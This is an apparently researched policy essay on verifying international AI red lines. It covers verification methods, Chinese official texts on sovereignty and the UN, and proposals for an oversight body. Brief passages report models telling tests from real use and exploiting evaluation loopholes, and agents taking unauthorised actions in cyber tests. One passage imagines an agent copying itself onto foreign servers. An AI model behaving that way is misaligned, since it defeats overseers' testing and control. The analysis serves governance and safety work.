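Two months after Shanghai, during the UN General Assembly, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, a non-profit, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. More than 300 prominent people have signed it. They ask governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable red lines", with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The signatories include Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, as well as the Beijing Academy of AI and Z.ai, the company formerly called Zhipu.

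In their explanatory notes, the organisers went further than the short text that the signatories endorsed. They suggested an international technical body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could independently verify that systems from any company or country respect the lines. They also warned that the notes may not reflect every signatory's views, so the document does not show that Yao or Xue support such a body.

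The 2026 target was weaker than it looked, because the organisers' own timetable ended at most with the start of negotiations. Governments would endorse a first set of lines at the AI summit in India in February, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance would define them in July, and at the end of the year a General Assembly resolution would invite negotiations or a ministerial statement would launch them. The campaign's account of its progress, which runs to mid-2026, lists contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries and six workshops in five countries, one of them during the India summit. It does not list any lines that governments endorsed, at the summit or elsewhere.

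The organisers are encouraged that the same six areas of risk came up in every workshop. But it is easier to agree that biological weapons or loss of control belong on the list than to agree on specific lines. Participants discussed such lines at the campaign's gathering of 76 experts in London, and The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) presents them as ideas with notable support, not as a full consensus. If invited experts could not settle the wording, governments are unlikely to do so by the end of December.

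### What is left in the London declaration

The London declaration of April 2026, which Tsinghua AIR published in English and Chinese, contains the word "verification" twice. One use refers to checking the identity of people who use powerful models, and the other to formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that software meets its specification. The signatories do not mention audits, safety cases or red lines, and they propose no way for one state to check another. The Chinese text does not contain *hecha*, the arms-control term for verification.

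Some checking of models and developers remains. Governments and developers should jointly set thresholds of cyberattack capability that trigger testing and a delayed release, and should write them into "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". The authorities should get early access to models that might help people make biological weapons, so that consequential judgements "are not left to developers alone". Nothing in the Shanghai summary is as firm about who does the testing.

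Each country would test models for itself. The English text calls on leading AI jurisdictions to develop "domestic capacity" to evaluate models. The Chinese translation uses *zizhu* (自主), meaning self-directed or under one's own control, which more strongly implies independence from others. Governments would mainly share signs of attacks and warnings of misuse with each other.

The change of subject explains much of this. The London meeting was about terrorists and criminals who use AI, whom Washington and Beijing both oppose. The two governments can exchange information about an attacker without opening their own laboratories. The Venice and Shanghai meetings were about the danger of frontier models themselves, which unavoidably raises the question of what a rival is training. The London signatories did say that loss of control lies ahead and that the world should prepare before capabilities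 emerge. They may have left out state-to-state checks because another threat was more urgent or because two years of asking had produced nothing, and the declaration is consistent with both explanations.

### The methods, from least to most intrusive

The Venice signatories named audits, software such as audit trails, and mechanisms built into AI chips. One other method requires more of the party being checked than these do, and the rest require less.

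**Declarations.** The mildest method is to ask developers and states to declare their AI activities. A declaration reveals only what a party is willing to admit, but it gives inspectors something to compare with later evidence, and a government that signs a false one takes a risk. The organisers of the Global Call point out that inspectors have overseen the destruction of every declared chemical weapons stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. But after Syria handed over its declared stocks, inspectors spent years on the gaps in its declaration. States could begin exchanging AI declarations at once, since the method needs no new technology.

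A large data centre is hard to hide. Satellites can photograph its buildings and cooling equipment, infrared cameras can detect its heat, and grid operators know how much power it draws. Trade records roughly indicate how many chips a country has imported. These methods don't need the other side's consent, and private researchers already use them to monitor the biggest sites. They reveal size and timing, but not whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, and they work badly for a modest cluster inside an ordinary cloud facility.

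The parties can test models and share the results, ideally using tests that the other side can repeat. This is the most developed method for checking a model, but it is getting less reliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that models now more often tell a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. Casper and Mindermann call such behaviour a major challenge to safety testing in practice. A company can also submit one version for testing and release another.

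**Tamper-evident logs and cryptographic proofs.** A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, or fingerprint, that changes if the file changes at all. A developer can hand over the fingerprints of its logs and saved models as it goes along while keeping the files private. An auditor who sees the files months later can then be sure they are the originals. If each log entry includes the fingerprint of the one before it, deleting or altering an entry breaks the chain. The technique is old and inexpensive, but it does not help if the developer logged false information or never logged the work at all.

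A zero-knowledge proof lets an outsider confirm that a computation had a certain result without seeing the inputs. In principle, a company could prove that the model it sells is the one it tested while keeping the weights secret. Producing such a proof takes far more computing than the work it covers, so the method suits small, well-defined claims much better than a whole training run.

An auditor with access to staff, systems and records can ask why a test is missing, read internal messages and see unpublished results, none of which is possible from outside the company. Auditors can still miss what the staff do not know or agree to conceal, and they depend on the company for explanations. Developers also now use AI to supervise AI. Casper and Mindermann warn that people may struggle to understand and verify this oversight, and an auditor who visits for two weeks will struggle more than the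 staff.

**Mechanisms on chips.** A chip could report its identity and location, or sign a record of the amount and kind of work it has done. Some current AI chips can already certify to a customer what software they are running, a feature that cloud companies sell to clients with confidential data. Protecting such a feature against the owner is much harder when the owner is a government that can examine the chip in a laboratory. The method also leaves out most chips already installed, which lack the mechanism. A chip that reports to a foreign verifier will also look much like a backdoor to its owner.

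**On-site inspection.** Inspectors who enter a data centre can count the chips, see how they are connected, read the meters and copy records. No inspection regime exists for AI, and the decades of experience from the nuclear and chemical regimes transfer only in part. Enriching uranium leaves particles that a swab can pick up years later, whereas training a model leaves almost nothing except the weights, which fit on a single disk even for a model with a trillion parameters.

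The order is approximate, because some governments might prefer an on-site audit, which is over in a few weeks, to a chip that transmits information about its owner for its whole working life.

### Checking one declared training run

A government might declare that one of its companies trained a model with 10^26 operations, a figure that American lawmakers have used as a threshold for frontier models, in 100 days from 1 March to 8 June. If each chip delivered 4×10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of the theoretical peak of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, the run would need about 29,000 chips.

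- 10^26 ÷ (4×10^14) = 2.5×10^11 seconds of work for a single chip.
- 2.5×10^11 ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 2.9 million chip-days.
- 2.9 million ÷ 100 days ≈ 29,000 chips.

If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the cluster draws roughly 40 megawatts. That is a lot of power, but many ordinary data centres use as much.

An inspector who wants to confirm the declaration has four things to establish.

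| Claim | Evidence the inspector needs | How a cheat could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| There were 29,000 chips | A count on site, or a signed report from each chip | Move chips in or out between visits |
| They worked for 100 days | Power meters and network records | Run other work that draws similar power |
| They did 10^26 operations on this model | Logs, saved weights and training data | Leave some of the work out of the logs |
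| Nothing else contributed | A full list of large clusters at home and of computing rented abroad | Keep one cluster off the list |

An inspector who knows exactly which chips ran and for how many days can calculate only the maximum computation they could have done. If engineers got 6×10^14 operations a second out of each chip instead of 4×10^14, the same cluster would have done 1.5×10^26 operations in the same 100 days. At the theoretical peak it would have done 2.5×10^26. To get a closer estimate, the inspector has to examine the work itself.

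An inspector can check a company's account of a training run by rerunning parts of it. Developers save a model's weights at intervals during training. Suppose the company saved 1,000 evenly spaced snapshots and handed over their fingerprints at the time. The inspector picks 20 intervals at random, loads the snapshot at the start of each, trains it on the logged data and checks whether the result matches the next snapshot. If the company falsified a tenth of the intervals, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. If it falsified only a hundredth, the chance falls to 18%. Rerunning 20 intervals takes 2% of the original run's computing, about 58,000 chip-days, which is feasible. The political obstacle is greater, because someone has to bring the weights and the training data to a place that both sides trust. Chips also round numbers slightly differently, so the match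 will be close but not exact, and a careful company could hide some falsification within that margin.

None of this addresses the last row of the table. An inspector can refute the declaration with one contrary fact, such as a snapshot dated February or a second cluster working on the same model, but to confirm it the inspector has to rule out every other cluster that might have helped. Sampling makes this easier. If the country has a million AI chips and a hidden run of the same size occupies 29,000 of them, a random sample of 100 chips has a 95% chance of including at least one of the 29,000. But this calculation assumes a complete list of the country's chips and a trustworthy record of what each has been doing, and no government can now offer a foreign inspector either.

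Even a fully verified declaration of a training run might matter less than it used to. Bengio, Clare and colleagues found that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. A government could accurately declare the training run but omit the later work that made the model dangerous. Negotiators would have to decide which operations an agreement covers before inspectors could usefully count them.

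### Verification before trust

Dong Ting, an associate professor and fellow at Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua, made the most direct recent Chinese case for verification in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026). She wrote it in August, just after Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during controlled cyber tests.

Dong thinks countries should cooperate first and rebuild trust afterwards, the reverse of what diplomats often say. During the Cold War, the two sides used seismic monitoring, satellite images and on-site inspections so that neither had to rely on the other's good intentions. She wants scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere to develop equivalent methods for AI now, while trust is scarce, because verification reduces the need for trust.

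Under her programme, independent testers would examine a model's most worrying abilities before release, using tests that others can repeat. After release, systems would keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Mathematical proofs would be used to check some of the code that models write, and researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory have a project to formally verify code produced by AI agents. Developers would use cryptography to prove claims to outsiders without revealing weights or data.

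Dong argues that US institutions largely set the standards by which US firms' models count as dangerous or safe, and that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have also served as "tools of industrial policy". The Venice statement, which Fu signed, uses the same terms. The two positions are compatible if Dong objects to who applies the terms, as she seems to. She also grants that, from Washington's perspective, a safety pledge without outside verification offers "scant reassurance".

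The history of nuclear arms control supports her analogy up to a point. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests after failing to agree on inspections. Regular on-site inspection of missile sites came only with the 1987 treaty, when relations were already improving. So verification came before trust where outsiders could do it without permission, but intrusive verification came only after some trust existed. For AI, the methods that need no permission reveal the least.

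Dong acknowledges that verification will not take politics out of technology, since people will still dispute where the red lines lie and where the test data come from. She adds that past arms control inspections offer only limited guidance. Because models are opaque, change quickly and may behave differently when they detect a test, she argues that checks have to be continuous, independent and jointly designed, and that their designers must assume the other side will try to cheat.

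She does not mention a limit that matters more for relations between states, which is that her proposals for AI leave out inspections, although she lists them among the things that worked in the Cold War. She proposes only tests, records and proofs, all of which concern particular models and their developers. A government could accept all of these and still keep foreign inspectors out of its data centres.

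## National sovereignty and the UN in Chinese official texts

In its official texts on AI, Beijing asks states to respect one another's sovereignty and to agree on rules through the United Nations. It neither invites nor refuses foreign inspectors. Whether its position allows outside checks depends on what the drafters meant by sovereignty, and the Chinese wording is sometimes more specific than the English.

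Four of the texts are easy to compare because China (2025) submitted them together, in both languages, to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development. They are the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, the Shanghai Declaration of July 2024, a September 2024 plan to help developing countries build their AI capacity, and the Global AI Governance Action Plan of 2025. The Declaration and the Action Plan were conference documents, and the government took more responsibility for them by submitting them as its own contribution than it had when they first appeared.

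### What the drafters mean by sovereignty

The Shanghai Declaration encourages countries to write AI strategies and laws "based on their own national conditions". It also calls for respect for the social systems, religious traditions and values of countries that receive AI products.

The Global AI Governance Initiative says that all states have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system, and that developing countries should have more say in the rules. It opposes "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures", Beijing's usual terms for American-led coalitions and export controls.

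Finally, the drafters say that no state may use AI to interfere in another. They list manipulating public opinion, spreading disinformation and disturbing another country's social order as forms of interference. Beijing has long applied similar ideas to the internet. In July 2026 it submitted a position paper to a new permanent UN forum on the security of information technology. *China's cyber governance stance hailed* (2026), from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, quotes experts who think Beijing's advocacy of "digital sovereignty" can help narrow the AI divide.

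Sovereignty in this sense gives a state power over foreign developers. Under the Chinese text of the Initiative, anyone who supplies AI to another country should follow that country's laws and "accept the jurisdiction" of those laws (接受他国法律管辖). The English translation omits that phrase. If Indonesian regulators demanded to examine a Chinese model before it went on sale in Jakarta, the developer could not cite the Initiative as grounds for refusing.

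Sovereignty does not by itself rule out outside inspection of a state's own laboratories. A state exercises its sovereignty when it consents to inspection, as China did when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. An official who cited sovereignty to justify a ban on inspectors would need a further premise, for instance that inspection always amounts to interference, or that the inspectors would work for a rival. None of the four texts contains such a premise.

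The scientists' proposals conflict with the official principle to very different degrees. In Beijing in 2024, the IDAIS signatories proposed auditors of national regulations. These auditors would judge a country's chosen path, and a country that failed an audit could lose access to global markets. That is close to what the Initiative's drafters opposed. An inspector who counts chips to check a declared training run would judge only whether the declaration is true, not the country's laws. Such inspections are far more intrusive than the audits, but easier to reconcile with sovereignty as Beijing has defined it.

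### From the Initiative to the Action Plan

Chinese diplomats warned about uncontrolled AI before the Initiative existed. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that humans must be able to press a stop button. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects this and similar statements. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development. MIRI chose quotations that suggest Beijing would cooperate. The officials it quotes call for common rules, risk warnings and UN leadership, but none mentions checking whether states follow the rules.

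The Initiative is dated 20 October 2023, the day the scientists' first meeting ended at Ditchley Park. It calls for a risk-based testing and assessment system, with AI managed according to its tier and category. It asks developers to make their systems easier to explain and predict, and to keep them under human control at all times. It also asks states, "especially major countries", to be prudent about military AI. It does not specify who would do the testing or whether one country would see another's results.

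The Initiative ends with the sentence closest to the scientists' idea of an international body. In the Chinese text, China "actively supports" discussing, within the UN framework, the creation of an international AI governance institution (国际人工智能治理机构), which commits it only to a discussion. The institution would coordinate (协调) major questions of development, safety and governance, but the text gives it no power to supervise or investigate. The English phrase, "an international institution to govern AI", suggests a somewhat stronger body.

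Even this modest proposal grew weaker over time. In the Shanghai Declaration it became a "governance mechanism of a global scope". Two months later, in its plan for developing countries, the government supported a global framework for assessing AI risks under the UN, and "joint risk assessment" of research and applications. The Chinese verb is *yanpan* (研判), to study and form a judgement, which experts can do from reports without access to the models. By 2025 the conference was asking states to support two mechanisms that the UN was already setting up, a scientific panel and a global dialogue.

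The tenth of the Action Plan's thirteen sections covers safety. It calls for prompt risk assessments, a testing and evaluation system, shared information on threats, emergency response and more research on making models interpretable. It also proposes "open platforms" for sharing best practices across borders.

Its most practical international idea about safety appears two sections later, under help for developing countries, where the conference encouraged leading AI countries to build platforms on which states would recognise one another's safety tests (安全测评互认平台). CnAISDA's Paris document had also treated shared testing platforms as a form of aid. Neither document suggests that the leading countries would use such a platform to check each other.

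### Xi Jinping on loss of control

Xi Jinping opened the 2026 World AI Conference on 17 July, his first in-person appearance there. He argued that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures to "forestall loss of control" (防范失控). In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies identifies this as his first known mention of loss of control in connection with AI specifically. He had raised it for future technologies in general at a Politburo study session in January.

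The phrase was new for Xi, but officials and technical experts had been using it for some time. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) had already found growing concern about loss of control in version 2.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework. Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks also matches TC260's categories.

Arcesati doubts that the speech proves Chinese leaders share Western safety researchers' worry that an AI might pursue its own goals. In Chinese policy, "control" has meant political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, used a broad notion of control that included preserving human judgement. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, writing in the same forum, noted how prominently Xi placed the subject, which leaders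 used to mention in a dutiful phrase near the end. She connects this with the progress of Chinese models, since a danger that once concerned only American laboratories now concerns Chinese ones too.

According to the bilingual text posted by Yunnan province's foreign affairs office, Xi called for laws and regulations, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. A government can do all of these without disclosing anything to another government. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China likewise expects the speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules for Chinese providers.

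In the next sentence Xi asked states to oppose "overstretching" national security in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reported this as a renewed objection to American policy, which it plainly was. Officials could also quote it against an American request to inspect a Chinese data centre, though those who favoured inspections could equally quote it to demand that they be reciprocal.

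Xi spoke of the UN's "important role", whereas the conference documents of 2024 and 2025 had called the UN the main channel. The weaker phrase may have been deliberate, because he celebrated the creation of WAICO in the same speech. But it is weak evidence of a change in position, since the conference chair's closing statement again referred to the UN's "central role".

### The Chair's Statement and the agents initiative

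Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) gives the fifteen-point English text. The chair repeated Xi's list of laws, monitoring, warnings and emergency response but left out the phrase "loss of control", keeping only the older wording that AI must always remain under human control.

The chair's statement goes further than any of the four earlier texts on one point. The chair warned that frontier AI could threaten critical infrastructure in finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. The chair also said the world's leading AI companies should conduct research "with prudence", equip large models with the necessary guardrails and deploy frontier models safely. This would apply to OpenAI and Anthropic as well as DeepSeek. But the chair did not propose that anyone check whether the guardrails work.

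Chinese commentary has presented the statement as a large step. Yao Xu of Fudan University (not the computer scientist Andrew Yao) treats its fifteen points as a new framework for global governance in *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement* (2026). He analyses the statement under four headings, including the values that AI should serve and the balance between development and security. Xinhua, the state news agency, published his article, so officials were at least content with that reading.

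The language on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, is stricter than the language on models. The chair said that agents "must operate with" defined limits on their authority and mechanisms for tracing their behaviour and raising alerts.

On the day of Xi's speech, the CAC and other bodies also proposed a non-binding international initiative on AI agents. According to CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026), states and companies would develop common ways of identifying agents, along with shared interfaces and communication rules, so that agents from different countries could work together. They would also add safeguards for design, deployment and operation, and clearer rules for moving data across borders. MLex's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for trusted, interoperable AI agents* (2026) emphasises the same combination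 of technical standards and shared infrastructure.

Identifying agents is a kind of registration, but it covers the product in use rather than the underlying model. If a Chinese agent booked a hotel in Bangkok and then attacked the hotel's network, a common identifier could help Thai police find out whose it was, but they would learn nothing from it about what the developer's unreleased models can do. Discussions at the conference also focused on products in use. Samm Sacks of New America, who attended, heard speakers ask whether humanoid robots should have identity numbers from factory to scrapyard, so that someone could monitor them in real time.

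The agents initiative also returns to sovereignty. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina reports that one section concerns "respecting diverse governance models". States would agree on how agents identify themselves and exchange messages, but each would keep its own rules about what an agent may do.

### Framework 3.0, at home and abroad

TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the committee worked under the CAC's guidance with research institutes and companies, and the series is meant to implement the 2023 Initiative. China's domestic technical guidance is thus formally based on a foreign-policy declaration. The first sentence of the preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) repeats a sentence from Xi's Shanghai speech word for word.

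The preface goes well beyond the speech, stating that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement at an accelerating pace. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed human foresight and control, a concern familiar to Western safety researchers.

In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the bodies that wrote the framework, described the layers of checking the drafters want within China: companies assess themselves, third parties check the results, and regulators review and spot-check. For the third parties' work Li used *heyan* (核验), an everyday word for checking something against the facts. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, admitted in the same report that China still lacks much of what this requires, including routine professional tests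 for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails.

The framework uses different vocabulary for relations with other countries. Two of its parts deal with cooperation, "Promoting openness and cooperation for joint governance and shared benefits" and "Deepening consensus on AI safety governance". The second takes up about two pages of the English version, compared with fourteen for an appendix on managing the risks of agents. The first heading has hardly changed since the original 2024 version of the framework. AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024) classifies that version as applying mainly to the private sector. The experts 央广网 interviewed described the international task as exchange, dialogue and linking up each country's rules.

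Chinese officials therefore do not object to independent checks as such. They want third parties to check Chinese companies on behalf of Chinese regulators, but none of these documents yet extends the idea to checks across borders.

### The words that appear and the words that do not

A reader can test this by searching for the relevant terms, including both Chinese words for verification, *hecha* (核查) and *yanzheng* (验证). The table covers the four texts that China sent to the UN and Xi's speech, each in Chinese and English, and the Chair's Statement in English.

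| Term | Where it appears | Who would act | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection, verification (核查 or 验证), audit (审计), registration or filing (注册, 备案) | Nowhere | – | – |
| Testing (测试) | Initiative | Nobody named | "promote" (推动) |
| | Shanghai Declaration | Each country, in light of its conditions | "encourage" (鼓励) |
| | Action Plan | Nobody named | "build" (建立) |
| Reviewable and traceable technology (可审核, 可追溯) | Initiative | Developers | "build" (打造) |
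| Traceability | Action Plan | Nobody named; concerns AI services | "explore" (探索) |
| | Chair's Statement | Whoever makes or runs AI agents | "must" |
| Mutual recognition (互认) | Action Plan | Leading AI countries, for safety tests | "encourage" (鼓励) |
| | Chair's Statement | All countries, for standards | "should" |

The word for filing (*bei'an*) is absent too. The drafters could have recommended China's own filing system to the world and did not.

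The closest reference to an audit is the adjective *ke shenhe* (可审核), which the official translation renders as "can be reviewed". It describes a quality that technology should have, but the text does not specify who would do the reviewing.

The English translation of the Initiative may also make its call for testing sound stronger than it is in Chinese. The Chinese text uses 应 ("should") to introduce the clauses on human welfare, sovereignty, peaceful use and equality, but the sentence on testing begins "promote the establishment of". The translation puts "we should" before almost everything, so testing appears to be as strong a duty as respect for sovereignty. Chinese officials often omit the modal verb out of habit, though, so the difference is at most a hint of a weaker commitment.

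Mutual recognition is the most promising item for anyone who wants outside checks, despite its mild wording. It means that one country accepts another's test results without repeating the tests, but states rarely do this on trust alone. China's laboratory accreditation body belongs to a long-standing international arrangement in which teams from other members visit and evaluate each body before the rest accept its certificates. An AI testing platform built on the same model would send foreign experts into Chinese testing laboratories, but not into the developers' data centres.

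The word search shows that foreign readers have not overlooked a verification proposal in these six documents, but it cannot establish what Beijing would accept in a negotiation.

### The argument for the UN

Beijing argues that rules made by a few states are illegitimate because AI affects everyone. It concludes that the UN, as the most representative forum, should lead, and that UN rules should respect national differences.

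The state-run Science and Technology Daily's *China Contributes to Global AI Governance* (2026) argues for broad participation because AI affects all nations, and complains of fragmentation. In a white paper on global governance, which CGTN published in full, the government blames the spread of "unilateralism, protectionism, and hegemonism".

This premise is flawed because only a few states have companies able to train frontier models. If the United States and China agreed to limit their own developers and inspect each other, they would bind only themselves and would not need a mandate from 190 other governments. Countries such as Kenya or Chile would be safer without having given up anything.

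Beijing would reply by citing its experience. When three nuclear powers banned atmospheric tests in 1963, China denounced the treaty as an attempt to preserve their monopoly and exploded its first bomb the next year. A limit on training runs agreed today could likewise preserve the leader's advantage. Chip export controls are an even clearer case, since the states they hurt had no part in making them. This objection is sound against rules that strong states impose on others or use to keep an advantage, but weak against equal limits that two rivals accept. Beijing's talks with Washington suggest that it recognizes this distinction.

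One argument for governing AI through the UN is that it is the most representative forum. Nearly every state belongs to it, while the G7, which has its own process on AI, excludes China. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang made the same case at Davos in January 2025, when he offered to work on "robust rules" with all countries under the UN.

However, representation does not give the UN the power to act. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and although Security Council resolutions can, China and the United States can each veto them. The Initiative also calls for decisions by consensus, and under a strict consensus rule the state that most needs inspecting can block inspections. It recommends a "gradual approach" as well, which is poorly suited to a technology whose abilities change within months.

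Chinese leaders have since become more impatient. At the 2025 conference the premier, Li Qiang, asked for a global framework "as soon as possible", and Xi wanted one "at an early date". The official texts do not make a practical argument for wide membership, but there is one. A company could hide a training run on chips rented in a third country, and two governments that inspect only each other would miss it. Any serious verification regime would eventually need to include the states that host large data centres. That is a reason to bring an agreement to the UN in the end, but not necessarily to begin there.

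**Leadership with respect for differences.** The two halves of this conclusion are in tension, because a common rule may not remain common for long if every state can adapt it to its national conditions. In CISS's *China's vision for global AI governance*, the Chinese scholar Xiao Qian, of Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua, finds national differences understandable but warns that global governance "cannot succeed if every country builds an entirely separate rulebook".

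Costigan raises a different doubt, about Beijing's sincerity. Taiwan is developing a language model using its own government data, minority languages and traditional characters, to depend less on Chinese models. She finds it hard to imagine that Beijing would support this, however often it calls for respect for other cultures. Beijing would answer that Taiwan is part of China and that the principle protects states. That would keep its position consistent, but Beijing would have to admit that the diversity it defends is the diversity of governments. Even if Beijing applies the principle selectively, that does not make the principle false.

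Xiao's problem is harder, and the best answer is to treat different subjects separately. States can differ on censorship, labour law or the use of personal data without much danger to their neighbours, but they cannot safely differ on whether a company may publish a model that helps terrorists make a pathogen. The Initiative already begins to draw this distinction by condemning the use of AI to endanger other states' sovereignty and calling for joint action against misuse by terrorists. A short list of prohibitions on conduct with cross-border effects would fit the official position quite comfortably.

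Xi and the conference chair both spoke of a "line of security" or "bottom line" (底线) that states must hold, but neither specified what lies below it, and Beijing has not drawn up a list of what does. Without such a list, a state could claim almost any practice as a national difference, and inspectors would have no common rule to check it against.

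## The scientists' proposed body, the UN machinery and the US–China channel

If governments agreed on a short list of prohibitions, someone would still have to keep it current, hear reports of breaches and decide how to respond. The IDAIS signatories have asked for an international body to do such work. Beijing officially looks to the United Nations, whose two new AI organs began work in 2026, and has also reopened talks with Washington. People call all of these international oversight, though the work ranges from writing reports to searching buildings.

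### Six jobs for a body

An international body could assess the science of AI, convene governments, set standards, keep a register, inspect, or impose penalties. The first three require little of member states. In a scientific assessment, experts review existing research and report what it supports, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. A week after the Oxford meeting in 2023, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023), including Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, suggested a similar panel for AI in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. A body that convenes governments gives officials a regular meeting and a staff to prepare it. A body that sets standards might write a common test of whether a model helps people make pathogens, which laboratories could use or ignore.

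A register requires more of states, because they must hand over information. Under a UN convention that China joined in 1988, states report the objects they launch into space. The UN publishes these reports without checking them, and governments usually describe their military satellites in very vague terms.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites but can do little to punish a state that cheats. Its board reports the state to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, chose a simpler penalty, banning trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty.

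### The body in the Venice statement

IDAIS's Venice statement called for a body that would do some of these jobs immediately and others later. It would bring together national AI safety authorities, which would cooperate on writing and auditing safety regulations in different countries. From the start, the body would ensure that states adopted minimum preparations, namely model registration, disclosure and tripwires. The authorities would also work with experts to set up incident reporting, write contingency plans and keep a list of proven practices up to date.

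Contingency plans are the least familiar item. If an AI agent built in one country began copying itself onto servers in a dozen others, a plan would already specify who calls whom, which cloud companies cut off the agent's access and who tells the public.

The body could later set standards for verification methods and commit to using them to enforce the system of safety cases within each country. States could support this with incentives and penalties. The signatories' one example was making market access depend on compliance with global standards. They saw the body as an initial mechanism, and in the longer term they wanted a regime that could prevent anyone from developing models that might cause a global catastrophe.

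The signatories wrote that the body would "ensure" that states carry out the minimum measures, but they gave it no means of doing so in its early years. If a member state passed a registration law and the country's largest developer did not register a training run, the body could read the law and question the national authority, but it could not discover the run until its members agreed on how to look for unregistered runs.

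An advantage of the market penalty is that members would apply it to one another, so the body would not need a Security Council. But it would hurt some developers much more than others. A company that sells chatbot subscriptions would lose its customers in every member country, while one that gives away its model weights, as several leading Chinese developers do, would lose less because people there could still download them.

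The nearest existing parallel is probably the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. Officials from member countries examine one another's laws and how well the authorities apply them. The task force also publishes a list of countries that fall short, and banks in those countries then find it harder to do business abroad. China has been a member since 2007 and received a team of examiners in 2018, so Beijing has already let foreigners assess its regulators on a subject with economic consequences. Banking is less sensitive than frontier AI, though, and the examiners did not ask to see anything as closely guarded as model weights.

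### What the signatories left open

The Shanghai signatories of July 2025 also wanted a body to coordinate standards and verification for red lines. According to Concordia AI, they also called for research on AI that is safe by design. The Venice body would mainly look at how well states had prepared, and the Shanghai body at what AI systems do. One institution could do both, but it would need lawyers to assess the states and engineers to assess the systems.

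Neither group settled who would belong. The Venice signatories wanted "AI safety authorities", but it is hard to say which office that would be in either the United States or China. When they met, China had no counterpart to the British and American institutes. It presented CnAISDA five months later, but CnAISDA cannot commit the government. The CAC can delay a chatbot's release but has no file on a model that the developer keeps in-house.

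Responsibility for oversight is hardly clearer on the American side. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate models before release. But President Trump's executive order of June 2026 chose the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to lead its voluntary access scheme, and gave the center's parent institute only a consultative role. Neither government could now send the Venice body an official with the legal power to keep a register of frontier models.

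The signatories also did not say how the body would vote. The IAEA's 35-member board can decide by majority, and no member has a veto. Under a majority rule for AI, states with no frontier developers could outvote the United States and China, which have most of them, and neither is likely to accept that. If the body needed consensus, a state under suspicion could block the inquiry into its own conduct. A compromise might give votes only to states that host large amounts of computing power, but this would deny votes to most of the countries that Beijing says it speaks up for.

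The Venice signatories also did not mention the United Nations. They praised two intergovernmental summits and the new safety institutes, and asked states to support "other global governance efforts". The body they proposed could be a UN agency, an independent organisation that reports to the UN, as the IAEA does, or a group of states without a treaty. Leaving out the UN was natural at the time, because it had no permanent organ for AI governance. Within two weeks, its members adopted the Global Digital Compact and committed to creating two.

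### The UN Panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly carried out that commitment in August 2025 with resolution 79/325, which created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Panel writes a yearly assessment of existing research on AI's capabilities, benefits and dangers. The Dialogue gives governments a place to discuss that assessment and their own policies.

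The Panel has 40 members from all five UN regions. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who helped convene IDAIS, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The two Chinese members are Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud computing business, and Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Neither is among the leading Chinese signatories of the IDAIS statements, so Bengio is the main personal link between those statements and the UN's work. When the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, the United States was one of two countries that voted against the appointments.

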